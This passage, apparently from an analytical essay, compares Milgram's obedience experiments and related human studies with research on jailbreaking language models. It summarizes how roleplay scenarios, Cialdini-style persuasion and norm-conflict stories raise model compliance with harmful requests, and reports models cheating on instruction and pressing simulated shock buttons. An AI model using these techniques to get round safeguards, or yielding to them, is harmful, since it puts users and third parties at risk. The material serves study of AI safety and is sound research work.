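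In the same study, Chowdhury and colleagues used a design close to the crossed one in the insurance example. They tested every combination of three parts of the roleplay: the persona, the scenario, and the closing instructions about the task and the form of the answer. Without a persona, adding the scenario to the instructions raised harmful answers by 38.4 points on average, and adding the instructions to the scenario raised them by 53.7. Each had a smaller effect when the other was absent. Adding the persona to both raised harmful answers by only 12.4 points. The persona, which gives these attacks their name, seems to contribute less than the scenario and the instructions.

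### How far the measurements reach

None of these papers uses its measurements to sort attacks into the two modes. Doing so is an interpretation that treats the harmfulness direction as a measure of whether the model recognizes harm. For roleplay, this measure may overstate recognition. The request is worded the same with and without the role, so any model that processed a harmful request and its harmless counterpart would still represent them somewhat differently, whether or not it recognized one as wrong.

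For disguised requests, the risk is the reverse. Chua and colleagues computed their prompt directions from 300 harmful and 300 harmless prompts, none of them hidden in code, and Zhao and colleagues found that the harmfulness direction varies between categories of harm. A weak signal on a disguised request could therefore mean that the model has not recognized the harm, or that it represents harm differently in code and a direction taken from ordinary requests misses it. The behavioural tests can help distinguish these cases. If a model complies with a disguised request but correctly describes the harm when asked separately what the code is for, the weak signal was misleading.

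The models are also mostly small. Chua and colleagues checked the basic structure in five families of models with 7 to 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets) and in two models with about 70 billion. Their training method needs access to a model's internals, so they could not try it on closed systems such as Claude or GPT. Outside researchers can study those systems much as psychologists study people, by asking questions, looking for hesitation, and changing one thing about the situation at a time.

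## Which human failures are cases of competing objectives?

The people who under-reported their income minutes after swearing to be honest put money ahead of a norm, which is one of the simplest cases of competing objectives. Obedience to authority is a better-known case but harder to interpret. In psychologist Stanley Milgram's experiments at Yale University in 1961 and 1962, many participants continued to hurt someone even though they gained nothing by it. Psychologists still disagree about what outweighed the norm against harm.

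Milgram (1963), in *Behavioral Study of Obedience*, traced the conflict to two ingrained dispositions, one against harming other people and one toward obeying legitimate authorities. Both are useful in ordinary life, where they seldom clash. Wei and colleagues describe a chatbot's goals similarly. So far, only the explanations are alike, and we need the tests of recognition, conflict and removed pressure to determine whether Milgram's participants overrode a norm.

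### The procedure and the first result

The 40 men in the first experiment, among them postal clerks, teachers, engineers and labourers, had volunteered for what they thought was a study of memory. Each met an accountant whom Milgram had trained to pose as another volunteer. They drew lots, rigged by Milgram so that the participant became the "teacher" and the accountant the "learner". The experimenter then strapped the learner into a chair in the next room and attached an electrode to his wrist.

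The teacher read pairs of words to the learner and tested him on them. For each wrong answer, the teacher had to press a switch on a shock generator, moving one switch higher each time. The 30 switches ran from 15 to 450 volts, with labels from "Slight Shock" to "Danger: Severe Shock" and finally "XXX". The learner received no shocks, but each teacher had felt a real 45-volt shock beforehand.

At 300 volts the learner pounded on the wall and stopped answering, and the experimenter told the teacher to count silence as a wrong answer. The learner pounded again after 315 volts and then made no further sound. When a teacher balked, the experimenter used up to four scripted prods in order. He asked the teacher to continue, then said that the experiment required it, then that it was absolutely essential, and finally, "You have no other choice, you must go on." He could not enforce this, and he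 had told each man that he could keep the $4.50 for coming whatever happened.

Nobody stopped before 300 volts. Five men stopped at 300, nine more stopped over the next five switches, and the other 26 went to 450. Fourteen Yale psychology students who had read a description of the experiment predicted, on average, that about 1% of people would go to 450 volts.

The clear norm violations in Milgram's experiment came after the learner pounded on the wall at 300 volts, when 35 of the 40 men gave at least one more shock. It is less clear whether the earlier shocks were violations, because Milgram describes the norm as one against hurting another person against his will, and the learner had not yet objected. He had volunteered and he kept answering, which Milgram thought a teacher might take as a sign that he was still willing.

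### Recognition, conflict and pressure

The men believed they were causing pain. When Milgram's team asked them afterwards to rate how painful the last few shocks were on a 14-point scale, the average answer was 13.42. That rating doesn't necessarily show that they thought giving the shocks was wrong. Their unprompted remarks during the session are better evidence that they did. Many said they disapproved of shocking a man who objected, and some called it stupid and senseless. The students' predictions also support this, since students who only read about the case expected almost everyone to stop.

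Participants showed extreme signs of conflict. They sweated, trembled, stuttered and dug their fingernails into their flesh. Fourteen had fits of nervous laughter, one so violent that the session had to stop. An observer described a confident businessman who was twitching and stammering within 20 minutes. At one point he pressed his fist to his forehead and muttered that they should stop, but he obeyed to the end.

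Some men stayed calm throughout, however, so this evidence is missing for them. *Conflict experience and resolution underlying obedience to authority* defines obedience as experiencing a demand as immoral and resolving the conflict in the authority's favour. By that definition, the calm participants did not obey in the strict sense. But the definition can't establish whether an override occurred, because it assumes one.

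Removing the pressure gives a more independent check. *Meta-Milgram* (Haslam, Loughnan and Perry, 2014) collects the results of all 23 conditions of Milgram's experiment, with the counts checked against his handwritten data sheets. The table shows how many participants went to 450 volts in some of these conditions. Unless noted otherwise, the teacher could hear the learner protesting in the next room.

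| Condition | Went to 450 volts |
|---|---|
| Learner only pounds on the wall (the 1963 experiment) | 26 of 40 |
| Learner's voice heard | 25 of 40 |
| Learner also mentions heart trouble | 26 of 40 |
| Learner agrees to take part only if he can leave when he wants | 16 of 40 |
| Learner in the same room | 16 of 40 |
| Teacher holds the learner's hand on the shock plate | 12 of 40 |
| Learner is a friend or relative | 3 of 20 |
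| Another person presses the switch | 37 of 40 |
| Experimenter leaves the room | 9 of 40 |
| Two experimenters give opposite orders | 4 of 20 |
| Two other teachers refuse | 4 of 40 |
| Teacher chooses the shock level | 1 of 40 |

When teachers could choose the shock level themselves, one in 40 gave the maximum shock. Milgram reported that 28 of them never went past the point where the learner first showed discomfort. The machine, the memory test and the learner's mistakes were the same as before, and only the orders were missing. If the norm against hurting people had failed to generalize to this unfamiliar setting, teachers should have given severe shocks even without orders. The result also counts against the idea that the participants simply enjoyed hurting someone.

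When the experimenter left the room and gave his orders by telephone, only nine of 40 participants continued to the highest shock. Several of the others kept giving the lowest shock while assuring him that they were raising the level. They would have had no reason to lie if they had seen nothing wrong with the shocks. When the experimenter came back, he could often get people who had refused by telephone to continue.

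### Why nearness mattered

The fourth test keeps the pressure but makes the norm harder to miss. Its result is less clear, because in Milgram's experiments it depends on how one makes the norm harder to miss.

The learner's words made little difference to obedience. When he shouted and demanded to be let out, 25 of 40 participants went to the end, compared with 26 when he only pounded on the wall and 26 when he mentioned a heart condition. Obedience was lower when he had insisted beforehand on being free to leave, but Haslam and colleagues found no statistically reliable effect after allowing for other differences between conditions.

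Physical closeness made a large difference. The number fell to 16 when the learner sat in the same room and to 12 when the teacher had to hold his hand on the plate. The script for the orders was the same in each case, though Haslam and colleagues note that the experimenter often went beyond its four prods. It is unclear why a wall should matter so much if the participants had recognized all along that the norm applied.

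One of Milgram's suggestions comes close to mismatched generalization. He proposed that people may learn not to harm others mainly by not harming those around them, and that this learning may not carry over to people who are out of reach. He also observed that the laboratory was new to most participants and that few standards seemed to apply to it directly.

But if teachers obeyed because they failed to connect the switch with hurting someone, obedience should have dropped once they could hear the learner demand to be released, and it barely changed. Much of the trembling and nervous laughter also comes from the version with the pounding, where the learner was most remote.

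More likely, closeness gave the norm more weight. Milgram compared the distant teacher to the crew of a bomber, who know that their bombs cause suffering but don't feel it. The version with friends and relatives fits this explanation well. They sat in the next room like the strangers, and their screams carried no more information, but the teachers cared more about them, and only three of 20 continued to the last shock.

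Attention complicates this, because someone can recognize that a norm applies and then let that recognition fade, or help it fade, because that makes it easier to go on. One participant said he had concentrated on pressing the switches and had begun to forget about the man in the next room, even though he could hear him. In pilot sessions where teachers could dimly see the learner through glass, they often looked away, and one said he hadn't wanted to see the results of what he had done.

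If the groups were alike, about a third of participants (25 minus 12, out of 40) would obey with the learner in the next room but not when in physical contact with him. Hardly any of them would have given such shocks without orders. Like some of the insurance clerks, they needed two causes, in this case orders and distance. This estimate is rough because Milgram ran his conditions one after another, with different people in each. He also never varied orders and distance together. Whenever the experimenter left, the learner stayed in the next room.

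The 12 teachers who continued even when they had to touch the learner are the clearest cases of an override. At 150 volts the learner demanded to be released and took his hand off the plate, and the experimenter ordered the teacher to force it back down. Anyone who obeyed knew whom he was hurting and that the man wanted it to stop.

Haslam and colleagues combined 21 of the conditions, with 740 participants, in a logistic regression, which estimates how each feature of a situation changes the odds of an outcome while holding the other features constant. Letting participants choose the shock level had the largest effect, cutting the odds of reaching 450 volts to about a sixteenth (coefficient −2.79; e^−2.79 ≈ 0.06). Features of the experimenter and his distance from the teacher predicted obedience about as well as features of the learner and the teacher's relation to him. One would expect this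 if two considerations competed, and it is hard to explain by authority alone.

### What the norm lost to

Describing obedience as one goal overriding another doesn't identify the overriding goal. *Participant concerns for the Learner in a Virtual Reality replication* reports that Milgram first offered several explanations, then settled on one, the agentic state, in his 1974 book *Obedience to Authority*. A person in this state acts as an instrument of someone else's will and feels no personal responsibility. On this explanation, the competing goal is to be a good subordinate.

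Some of the evidence fits. One man told the experimenter that he was not going to kill the learner and repeatedly asked who would take responsibility. When the experimenter said he would, the man continued to 450 volts. When participants only read out the words and somebody else pressed the switch, 37 of 40 stayed to the end.

If the agentic state worked completely, though, obedience would hardly be a case of one objective overriding another. A person who thinks that the rule against harm covers only their own acts, and that these acts belong to the experimenter, has misjudged the scope of the norm and has no conflict to resolve. The participants' distress suggests that most of them never reached such a state, or not for long. The theory also does little to explain why so many people resisted, which is the main criticism in the Association for Psychological Science's *Social Identification,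 Not Obedience, Might Motivate Unspeakable Acts*.

The psychologists Stephen Reicher and Alexander Haslam (a different Haslam from the one who combined Milgram's conditions) proposed instead that people continued because they identified with the experimenter and accepted scientific progress as a cause worth some unpleasantness. They called this engaged followership. On this account, people put another moral commitment ahead of the norm. The more they identify with the experimenter, the more they should obey, as Le and Caspar (2026) state in *The effect of experimenter identification on (dis)obedience and its mechanisms*. With Joanne Smith, Reicher and Haslam asked psychologists and students to judge how strongly a teacher would identify with the experimenter and with the learner in 15 of Milgram's conditions, and compared these ratings with the rates of obedience.

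They also drew on a partial replication that Jerry Burger of Santa Clara University published in 2009. Burger stopped every session at 150 volts, when the learner first demands to be let out, because most of Milgram's participants who passed that point continued to the highest voltage. He also screened out volunteers the experiment might harm. The share of people ready to continue past 150 volts was only a little lower than Milgram's, so the original result was probably not peculiar to the early 1960s. But because Burger stopped at 150 volts, his study can't show how many people would have continued through the learner's later screams.

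Reicher and Haslam were interested in how people responded to the prods. Robbins summarizes their argument in *Milgram's subjects were never aligned*. The fourth prod is the only direct order, and nobody who heard it continued. The second prod, which appeals to the needs of the experiment, often worked. If people were obeying orders, we would expect the fourth prod to work best.

The order of the prods weakens this argument. Participants heard the fourth prod only after resisting the other three, so those who heard it were the most determined to stop. To compare an order with an appeal to science, researchers would have to give each to equally reluctant people.

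A further difficulty is that people also obeyed when the authority was not a scientist. In one condition the experimenter left and put another supposed volunteer in charge of choosing the shocks, and 11 of 20 participants continued to the end. When the experiment moved from Yale to a shabby office in Bridgeport, an industrial city, under the name of an unknown company, 19 of 40 participants obeyed fully. This was fewer than in the comparable condition at Yale, but Haslam and colleagues found no reliable effect of the setting.

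### The recordings

Both accounts assume that obedient participants thought they were carrying out a proper scientific procedure. David Kaposi and David Sumeghy tested this assumption in a 2026 analysis in *Political Psychology*. Petrova (2026) reports in *Audio tapes reveal mass rule-breaking in Milgram’s obedience experiments* that they checked 136 full audio recordings, from four conditions close to the standard one, to see whether each teacher had followed his instructions.

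The instructions required the teacher to follow five steps for every shock: read the question, judge the answer, announce the voltage, press the switch and read out the correct answer. Kaposi and Sumeghy counted a violation when a teacher skipped a step or defeated its purpose, for example by reading the next question while the learner was screaming and could not hear it.

None of the fully obedient participants followed the procedure from start to finish. On average, they violated it in 48.4% of their shock sequences. Participants who eventually refused violated it in 30.6% of their sequences before refusing, and some of them made no errors at all. The participants who continued to the last shock were therefore less careful, on average, about the memory test that was supposed to justify the shocks.

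Violations became more common once the learner began to protest, and obedient participants sat through more of the protests. This could explain part of the gap, but a comparison Robbins reports suggests it doesn't explain all of it. Obedient participants talked over the learner in 28.7% of the sequences with protests, compared with 9.4% for those who later quit, and they did it more often at every protest. Their violations also stayed frequent after the learner fell silent, when there was no longer any noise to distract them.

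These results fit poorly with engaged followership. A teacher who cared about research on memory would presumably want the learner to hear the question. But stress can make a committed person careless, and Kaposi and Sumeghy acknowledge that recordings of behaviour do not reveal motives. Reicher and Haslam could also say that participants were loyal to the experimenter but had only a vague idea of what his science required. The results fit the agentic state poorly too, since a person acting as an instrument of the experimenter's will should follow his instructions.

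Kaposi and Sumeghy suggest that participants were under coercive control. The experimenter rarely corrected a skipped step, so the stated rules gradually stopped mattering, but participants were still expected to give more shocks. An earlier Open University article makes a related point about the experimenter's politest prod. In one exchange, a teacher who is getting no answers asks whether the learner is all right, and the experimenter replies only "Please continue". On this reading, the norm was outweighed by participants' wish to get through a situation they could see no way out of.

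*Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner* lists other, more ordinary explanations, including the social rule against suddenly and openly defying a person in authority, and the tendency to carry on with something one has begun. Neither of these requires much devotion to science or a special state of mind. The second fits the experiment's design, since the first switch gave only 15 volts and each further step was small.

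Reluctance to make an open break probably explains the widest range of results. It explains why the experimenter lost much of his influence when he left the room, and why some participants then lied to him. They were sabotaging his research, so they can't have been serving it, but they still avoided telling him that they refused. It also explains why so few people continued after two other teachers had refused, which made refusal less awkward. The Open University article claims that participants quit as soon as they found the experimenter rude, as one would expect if courtesy had been keeping them there. This doesn't rule out the other motives, and different participants may have had different ones.

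If the participants did not believe the shocks were real, there was no norm failure to explain. Milgram reported that, with few exceptions, they were convinced. Others have doubted this since at least 1968, when Martin Orne and Charles Holland argued that participants could infer from the setting that nobody was being hurt. If an experimenter sits calmly while a man screams next door, a participant has reason to think the man is safe. Haslam and colleagues agree that many participants seem to have been sceptical, and say that Milgram's own notes suggest some conditions were hard to take seriously.

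Disbelief plausibly explains why some participants stayed calm, so the count of 26 probably overstates the number of overrides. It doesn't explain the other participants' behavior well, because people who thought the shocks were fake would have had little reason to tremble, or to secretly press the lowest switch while telling the experimenter otherwise.

### Nurses and telephone orders

Nurses working in a hospital know their duties and have no reason to suspect an experiment. In a study published in 1966, the psychiatrist Charles Hofling and colleagues had a man telephone nurses on their wards, introduce himself as a doctor they had never met, and ask them to give a patient a drug at well above the maximum dose printed on the box. Hospital rules forbade nurses to act on such a call. The drug was actually a harmless substance that the researchers had placed on the ward. Nearly all of the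 nurses started to give the drug, and an observer stopped them. Most nurses who only read about the situation said they would have refused.

The evidence that the nurses overrode a norm is weaker than in Milgram's experiment, though this study is often described as Milgram's result in real life. Some nurses said afterwards that they had noticed the dose was excessive, and others said they had not. Only those who noticed could have overridden a norm against giving it. The drug was also unfamiliar, so even a nurse who read the label might reasonably have assumed that the doctor, who seemed confident, knew when the limit could be exceeded. In Reason's terms, much of this looks like a mistake by someone who meant to keep the patient safe.

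In a 1977 study by Steven Rank and Cardell Jacobson, by contrast, most nurses did not give an excessive dose that a doctor had ordered by telephone. This time the drug was Valium, which nurses knew well, and the nurses were free to talk to colleagues before acting.

Familiarity with the drug should help a nurse recognize that the order was dangerous. The chance to consult others could help with this too, but it could also weaken the pressure to obey, since a nurse whose colleague agrees that the dose is too high no longer has to stand up to the doctor alone. Rank and Jacobson changed familiarity and the chance to consult at the same time, so their result can't show which mattered more.

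An interview with one of Milgram's participants, a nurse, suggests a further difference. She had gone to 450 volts while voicing doubts. At the hospital, she explained, she could ask a doctor several times whether he really wanted such a dose and then take the matter to a supervisor. In the laboratory she did not know what rights she had. She questioned the voltage much as she would question a prescription, but when the experimenter told her to go on, she had no supervisor to turn to and no next step. In Rest's scheme this is partly a failure of implementation. Her account does not show that the hospital was safe, though, since she could remember questioning a dose only once in six years.

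### How people live with an override

Most people who act against a norm still think of themselves as decent. The psychologist Albert Bandura attributed this to "moral disengagement." People ordinarily keep to their standards because they would condemn themselves for breaking them. They can avoid that self-condemnation without giving up the standards by changing how they think about a particular act.

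Bandura described several ways of doing this. A person can see the act as serving a worthy purpose, give it a milder name, or compare it with something worse. They can assign responsibility to whoever gave the order or spread it across a group. They can also play down the harm, or decide that the victim deserved it or counts for less than other people.

Milgram's experimenter gave the teachers several ways to justify continuing. He presented the shocks as a contribution to knowledge, said that they caused no permanent tissue damage, and accepted responsibility when asked. Some teachers also looked away from the learner, which kept them from seeing his distress. Kaposi and Sumeghy's recordings may contain another example. According to Robbins, obedient participants skipped announcing the voltage more often than those who later refused, and Milgram had included that step partly to remind teachers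 how strong the shocks were becoming. Robbins takes this to mean that the obedient participants had stopped telling themselves what they were doing, though they may only have been in a hurry to finish.

Moral disengagement offers a reason why an override may leave so little trace. We can't tell from it which goal outweighed the norm, since fear, loyalty, money or embarrassment could each lead someone to look for an excuse. But an excuse is some evidence of recognition, because someone who needs one has usually noticed that there is something to excuse. It is stronger evidence when it comes before the act. The man who asked who would take responsibility did so while he was still deciding whether to press the next switch, whereas an excuse first given in an interview may have occurred to the person only when somebody asked.

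With repetition, the excuse can also become a belief. Someone who has followed harmful orders for years may come to think that only the person who gives an order is responsible for it, and may follow the next one without hesitation or distress. If asked whether the norm against harm applies, they might sincerely say no. A failure that began as a case of competing objectives would then pass every test for mismatched generalization, unless someone knew how the person had behaved the first few times.

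## Do models give way under the same pressures as people?

Many of Milgram's participants seem to have found it easier to go on than to openly defy the experimenter beside them. A language model doesn't face anyone in person, but it was trained on a great deal of text in which people defer to experts, return favours and finish what they have started, so similar pressures might still work on it. Researchers have tested for such effects using techniques from the psychology of persuasion and replications of Milgram's experiment.

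### Seven principles of persuasion

The psychologist Robert Cialdini groups the ways of winning someone's agreement under seven principles. People are more likely to agree with an authority, someone they like, someone who has done them a favour (reciprocity), or a member of their own group (unity). They are also more likely to agree if time is short (scarcity), if other people are doing the same thing (social proof), or if they have already agreed to something similar (commitment).

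Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2026), in *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests*, tested all seven principles on Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, which are reasoning models that write out intermediate steps before they answer. Every request asked for help making a regulated substance. For each principle, the researchers wrote one message that used it and a control message of similar length and tone that did not. For authority, a famous scientist asked the question in one version and a stranger in the other. They ran 500 conversations for each combination of model, substance, principle and version, for a total of 126,000.

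The models complied in 35.3% of the control conversations and 51.3% of those with persuasion. Dolan (2026) reports in *Human psychology tricks can bypass AI safety guardrails* that these figures include partial answers, which left out details such as exact measurements. Persuasion raised compliance in all 21 pairings of model and principle, and 19 of the increases were statistically significant.

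*Call Me A Jerk* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot in which the effect was much larger. In 28,000 conversations with GPT-4o mini, an older model without a reasoning step, persuasion raised compliance from 33.3% to 72.0%. Some requests also concerned a restricted substance, but others only asked the model to insult the user. The table gives the pilot's figures for the insults beside those of the main study.

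| Principle | 2026: control | 2026: persuasion | 2025 insults: control | 2025 insults: persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | 25% | 35% | 32% | 72% |
| Commitment | 47% | 83% | 19% | 100% |
| Liking | 19% | 26% | 28% | 50% |
| Reciprocity | 24% | 31% | 12% | 23% |
| Scarcity | 54% | 63% | 13% | 85% |
| Social proof | 57% | 76% | 90% | 96% |
| Unity | 23% | 45% | 2% | 47% |

The models, the requests and the persuasive messages all changed between the two studies, so it's unclear whether reasoning explains the smaller effect in 2026. Testing this would require running the same model on the same messages with reasoning on and off.

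### What else changed with the wording

Compliance with the control messages in the 2026 study ranged from 19% to 57%. That 38-point range is wider than the effect of any single persuasion principle, the largest being 36 points for commitment. All the controls asked the same three models about the same six substances, so the differences must come from how the researchers phrased the question and what text they put around it. The control for commitment was the bare question, and the models complied with it 47% of the time, more often than with four of the seven persuasive messages.

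In the pilot, the control message for social proof told GPT-4o mini that only 8% of other models had agreed to the request. That should have discouraged it, yet it agreed 90% of the time. Something else in the message must have led it to produce the insult. Meincke and colleagues' experiments are sound for comparing each persuasive message with its own control, but they were not designed to explain why the controls differ. Wording may therefore matter a good deal apart from any social pressure.

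Some of the persuasion may have changed the model's judgement of the request rather than overridden its rule against helping. In 2026, authority, social proof and unity raised compliance by 10 to 22 points, and the messages that used them also made an innocent purpose more likely. If an eminent scientist asks a chemistry question, or if students commonly study the topic, a model may reasonably conclude that the rule applies less strongly. A compliment, a favour or a shortage of time doesn't make a dangerous request any safer, and those three principles raised compliance by only 7 to 9 points. This reading is tentative, because Meincke and colleagues warn that the size of each effect depended heavily on how they worded the principle.

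The choice of substances also limits the result. After a first round of tests, the researchers kept substances that the models neither always refused nor always helped with. This makes an effect easier to detect, but it means the study covers requests on which the models already followed the norm inconsistently. If a model answers the bare question almost half the time, it is hard to call another answer a failure of a norm it ordinarily follows. The 16-point effect can't be extrapolated to requests that models refuse nearly every time.

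The reasoning models sometimes noticed the tactic, and one wrote that the user was trying to butter it up. Meincke and Shapiro told Dolan that compliance then plummeted, which does resemble how people often react when they feel manipulated. They also said they had to make their messages subtler for the newer models, so the main study measures persuasion that the researchers had already adjusted to escape notice.

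### The same instructions for people and models

The persuasion studies had no human participants, so they can't show whether people would have yielded more or less. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) compared people and models directly in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*. Volunteers wrote instructions telling someone else how to report a series of die rolls, where higher reports earned more money. Some asked for honest reports and some asked for outright cheating. The researchers then gave the instructions to language models and to 975 people who were paid to follow them. They repeated the experiment with a tax game much like the one Zickfeld and colleagues used to test honesty oaths.

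When told to cheat fully, people complied about 25% to 40% of the time. The models (GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3) complied about 95% of the time in the dice task and 60% in the tax task. The gap remained when people received the instructions written for models and models received those written for people. All four models are now several generations old.

A written instruction from an unseen stranger and a small payment are weak pressures, and most people resisted them. Milgram likewise found that far fewer participants obeyed when the experimenter gave orders by telephone than when he was in the room. The models gave way under the same weak pressures, which suggests that an instruction alone has much of the effect on a model that the experimenter's presence had on a person.

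But the models may never have held a norm against misreporting dice rolls. When researchers added a general reminder that dishonesty violates fairness and integrity, the three newer models still cheated more often than not. An explicit ban on misreporting the rolls, placed at the end of the user's message, worked best. The most effective honesty oath for people also named the exact act, but the ban may have worked on models only because they follow the firmest and most recent instruction.

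### Models in Milgram's laboratory

In May 2026, two researchers published a version of Milgram's experiment in which 11 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, played the teacher, who had 12 shock buttons. A program played the experimenter and the learner from a fixed script. The learner called the shocks very painful at buttons 7 and 8, asked to stop at 9 and 10, and stopped responding after 11. At each turn, the model had to begin its reply with a word for pressing or refusing, and could then add a comment. The experimenter responded to each of the first five refusals by insisting that the model continue, and a sixth refusal ended the session.

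The researchers varied three things. They either kept the model's comments in the conversation record it received on later turns or deleted them, leaving only the words for its actions. The experimenter's last demand was either Milgram's own or a threat to shut the model down. In half of the sessions, the program pressed every odd-numbered button for the model and recorded this as the model's own choice. Each model had 30 sessions in each of the eight resulting conditions. The table shows how many sessions ended with the last shock, out of 120 with comments kept and 120 with comments deleted.

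| Model | Comments kept | Comments deleted |
|---|---|---|
| LFM2-24B | 113 | 117 |
| Gemma-3n | 83 | 119 |
| gpt-oss-20B | 84 | 99 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 8 | 66 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 28 | 33 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 10 | 18 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0 | 11 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 2 | 5 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 1 | 2 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 0 | 0 |

Ten of the 11 models reached the final shock at least once, and the researchers conclude that most models reached or approached it. But only 800 of the 2,640 sessions (30%) ended there, and three models account for 615 of those. In Milgram's first experiment, 65% of participants went to the end. The spread between models, from none of Kimi-K2.5's sessions to 96% of LFM2-24B's, matters more than the average. People's obedience varied about as widely, but only when Milgram changed the situation.

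The threat of shutdown made almost no difference, as 31% of sessions reached the end with it and 30% without it. This is a weak test of whether models respond to threats, because the experimenter made the threat only after a model had refused several times.

The researchers also report that models expressed distress while they kept pressing, as Milgram's participants did. They did not count these expressions, so it is not known how common they were or whether they came before refusals. A model's written distress is weaker evidence of conflict than a person's trembling, because accounts of Milgram's experiment often describe distressed teachers, and a model playing a teacher would probably write the same way. Sessions in which a model refused and then gave in are better evidence. In some, gpt-oss-20B refused at the first button but still went on to the twelfth.

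For the two gpt-oss models, however, the procedure may have turned refusals into compliance. If a reply contained no recognizable word for pressing or refusing, the program discarded it without recording it and asked again, up to ten times. The gpt-oss models produced far more of these unusable replies than the others. For gpt-oss-20B, they outnumbered properly formatted refusals by more than four to one in every condition. The researchers believed that most of the unusable replies were refusals but had not checked.

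To see how much this could matter, suppose a model refuses to press a certain button nine times out of ten, always in the wrong format, and otherwise presses it. It has about a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) of refusing ten times in a row, which ends the session. The other 65% of the time, the program eventually gets a press and records that the model pressed without objecting. Leaving out both gpt-oss models lowers the share of completed sessions from 30% to 26%. The formatting problem can't explain the results for Gemma-3n and LFM2-24B, which hardly ever broke the format.

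### Obeying or continuing a pattern

The two researchers suggest that the models may not have been obeying in any real sense. After many presses in a row, the most likely next entry in the record is another press. On this hypothesis, the model continues the pattern even as the meaning of the act changes. The small steps on Milgram's shock generator may have kept people going in a similar way.

The sessions with DeepSeek-V3 provide the most striking evidence. When the program pressed no buttons for the model and the model's comments stayed in the record, it never gave the last shock in 60 sessions. With the comments deleted, it gave the last shock in 34 of 60. The hypothesis predicts this result, since a list of presses is a purer pattern without remarks breaking it up. But the deleted remarks would often have included the model's own worries about the learner. Rereading those worries would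 remind the model of the norm, so deleting them would raise compliance whether or not patterns influence the model. Milgram's obedient participants may have lost a similar reminder when they skipped announcing the voltage.

The presses made on the models' behalf are less informative. They raised the share of completed sessions from 26% to 35%, but they also halved the number of decisions a model had to make. If a model had a fixed 10% chance of stopping for good at each button, regardless of what came before, it would get through 12 decisions 28% of the time and six decisions 53% of the time. Having fewer decisions could therefore, on its own, produce a larger increase than the one the researchers found. They did find that the first refusal came about half a button later than the skipped turns alone would explain, but they didn't test whether the difference was statistically significant.

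They propose a better test in which the model can't see its past actions. If the model complies because it is continuing a pattern, compliance should then fall. A version without orders, like the one in which Milgram let teachers choose the shock level, would also help. The experimenter told the model to press in all eight conditions, so obeying an order and continuing the pattern always led to the same action.

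If a model complies because it is continuing a pattern, that would still be a case of competing objectives, with text prediction outweighing safety. But the goal it gave way to would have nothing to do with authority, unlike the motives of Milgram's participants on almost any account.

### Millière's argument about deliberation

In *Normative Conflicts and Shallow AI Alignment* (*Philosophical Studies*, 2025), the philosopher Raphaël Millière argues that people and models face the same kind of conflict but only people have a good way of dealing with it. He starts from three norms that developers try to instil: be helpful, be honest and avoid harm. These norms conflict when a model can't follow one without violating another. If a student preparing for a debate needs the best arguments for a hateful position, a model can't supply them without producing hateful material.

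Millière sorts jailbreaks by whether they disguise the request, supply examples of bad behaviour to copy, assign a role, or exploit a conflict of norms. He considers the last kind the most effective and the hardest to stop. These attacks either force a bad trade-off between norms or make the norm against harm seem irrelevant in the situation described, so that no conflict arises.

People often face conflicts of this kind, and Millière uses a distinction from the philosopher W. D. Ross to explain how they resolve them. A promise creates a duty that holds unless something more important overrides it. If keeping the promise would mean failing to prevent a serious accident, a person can weigh the two duties and conclude that, all things considered, they ought to break the promise. Psychologists describe this weighing as a slow process that can correct a quick first reaction. Con artists who pose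 as colleagues to extract passwords use urgency, guilt and respect for rank to try to prevent this weighing. According to Millière, they succeed mainly when the victim is too rushed, tired or upset to stop and think.

In his view, training on human preferences gives a model no such process. It strengthens dispositions to answer certain kinds of prompts in certain ways but leaves the underlying abilities in place. He calls this alignment shallow. When a prompt activates two dispositions at once, the model follows the one that the wording activates more strongly. Developers can train against each new attack, but they will always be responding after it has appeared.

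A referee objected that models might simply fail to notice that a story is absurd, whereas a person would see through a request about a kindly relative who recited weapon recipes at bedtime. Millière replies that many successful attacks tell a perfectly plausible story, and that the conflict in the debate example would remain if the student were real. He adds that models can identify the absurd stories as unusual when asked, so they don't lack the knowledge. An absurd story is also seldom enough by itself. It helps by making the request less like the typical harmful requests used in training, but the model gives way because of the conflict inside the story.

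The point about plausible stories is the strongest. A model's ability to spot an absurdity when asked doesn't show that it spotted it while answering, just as a clerk's later admission doesn't show that they had the rule in mind at the time. The last part of the reply is a large concession. If the story works by moving the request outside the range of safety training, these attacks also depend on mismatched generalization, and without separate tests we can't tell whether that or competing objectives contributes more.

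It is also unclear whether attacks that exploit conflicting objectives are the hardest to stop. The training that Chua and colleagues tried stopped nearly all attacks that used persuasion or stories, but on the two smaller models it did little against requests hidden in code. Millière also expects methods that alter a model's internals to make it refuse many more harmless requests, but Chua and colleagues' training reduced such refusals on one benchmark.

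### Does deliberation protect people?

Milgram's results are awkward for Millière because many obedient participants seem to have deliberated. They objected aloud and then pressed the next switch. Millière lists four things that proper deliberation requires: detecting the conflict, judging how much each norm matters, settling the conflict on principle, and acting on the result. Many of Milgram's participants did the first and probably the second, but they failed to act on what they thought, and more deliberation might not have changed that.

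He anticipates the general objection that people also give in to such pressure. He replies that they do so when something interferes with deliberation, and that their capacity to deliberate still explains why they resist so much better than models. Stress and an insistent experimenter could certainly interfere. But if we judge whether deliberation worked only by whether people resisted, no result could count against the explanation. Testing it requires an independent measure, such as whether people obey less when they have more time to think.

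The results of Köbis and colleagues support the claim that people resist pressure better than models do, at least pressure to cheat, but they don't show that deliberation is the reason. Someone who refuses to lie about a die roll may feel an immediate dislike of lying, without weighing anything. That dislike would also be a disposition, though a stronger one than the models had.

Reasoning models offer a more direct test because they write out something that looks like deliberation. Millière examined DeepSeek R1, released in early 2025, and found cases in which it raised a safety concern in its reasoning but still gave the harmful answer. In other cases it refused, but only after writing out the dangerous material in its reasoning. He saw more promise in an OpenAI method that trains a model to reason about the text of its safety rules, though o1, the first model OpenAI trained this way, still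 gave way to 28% of attacks on one benchmark.

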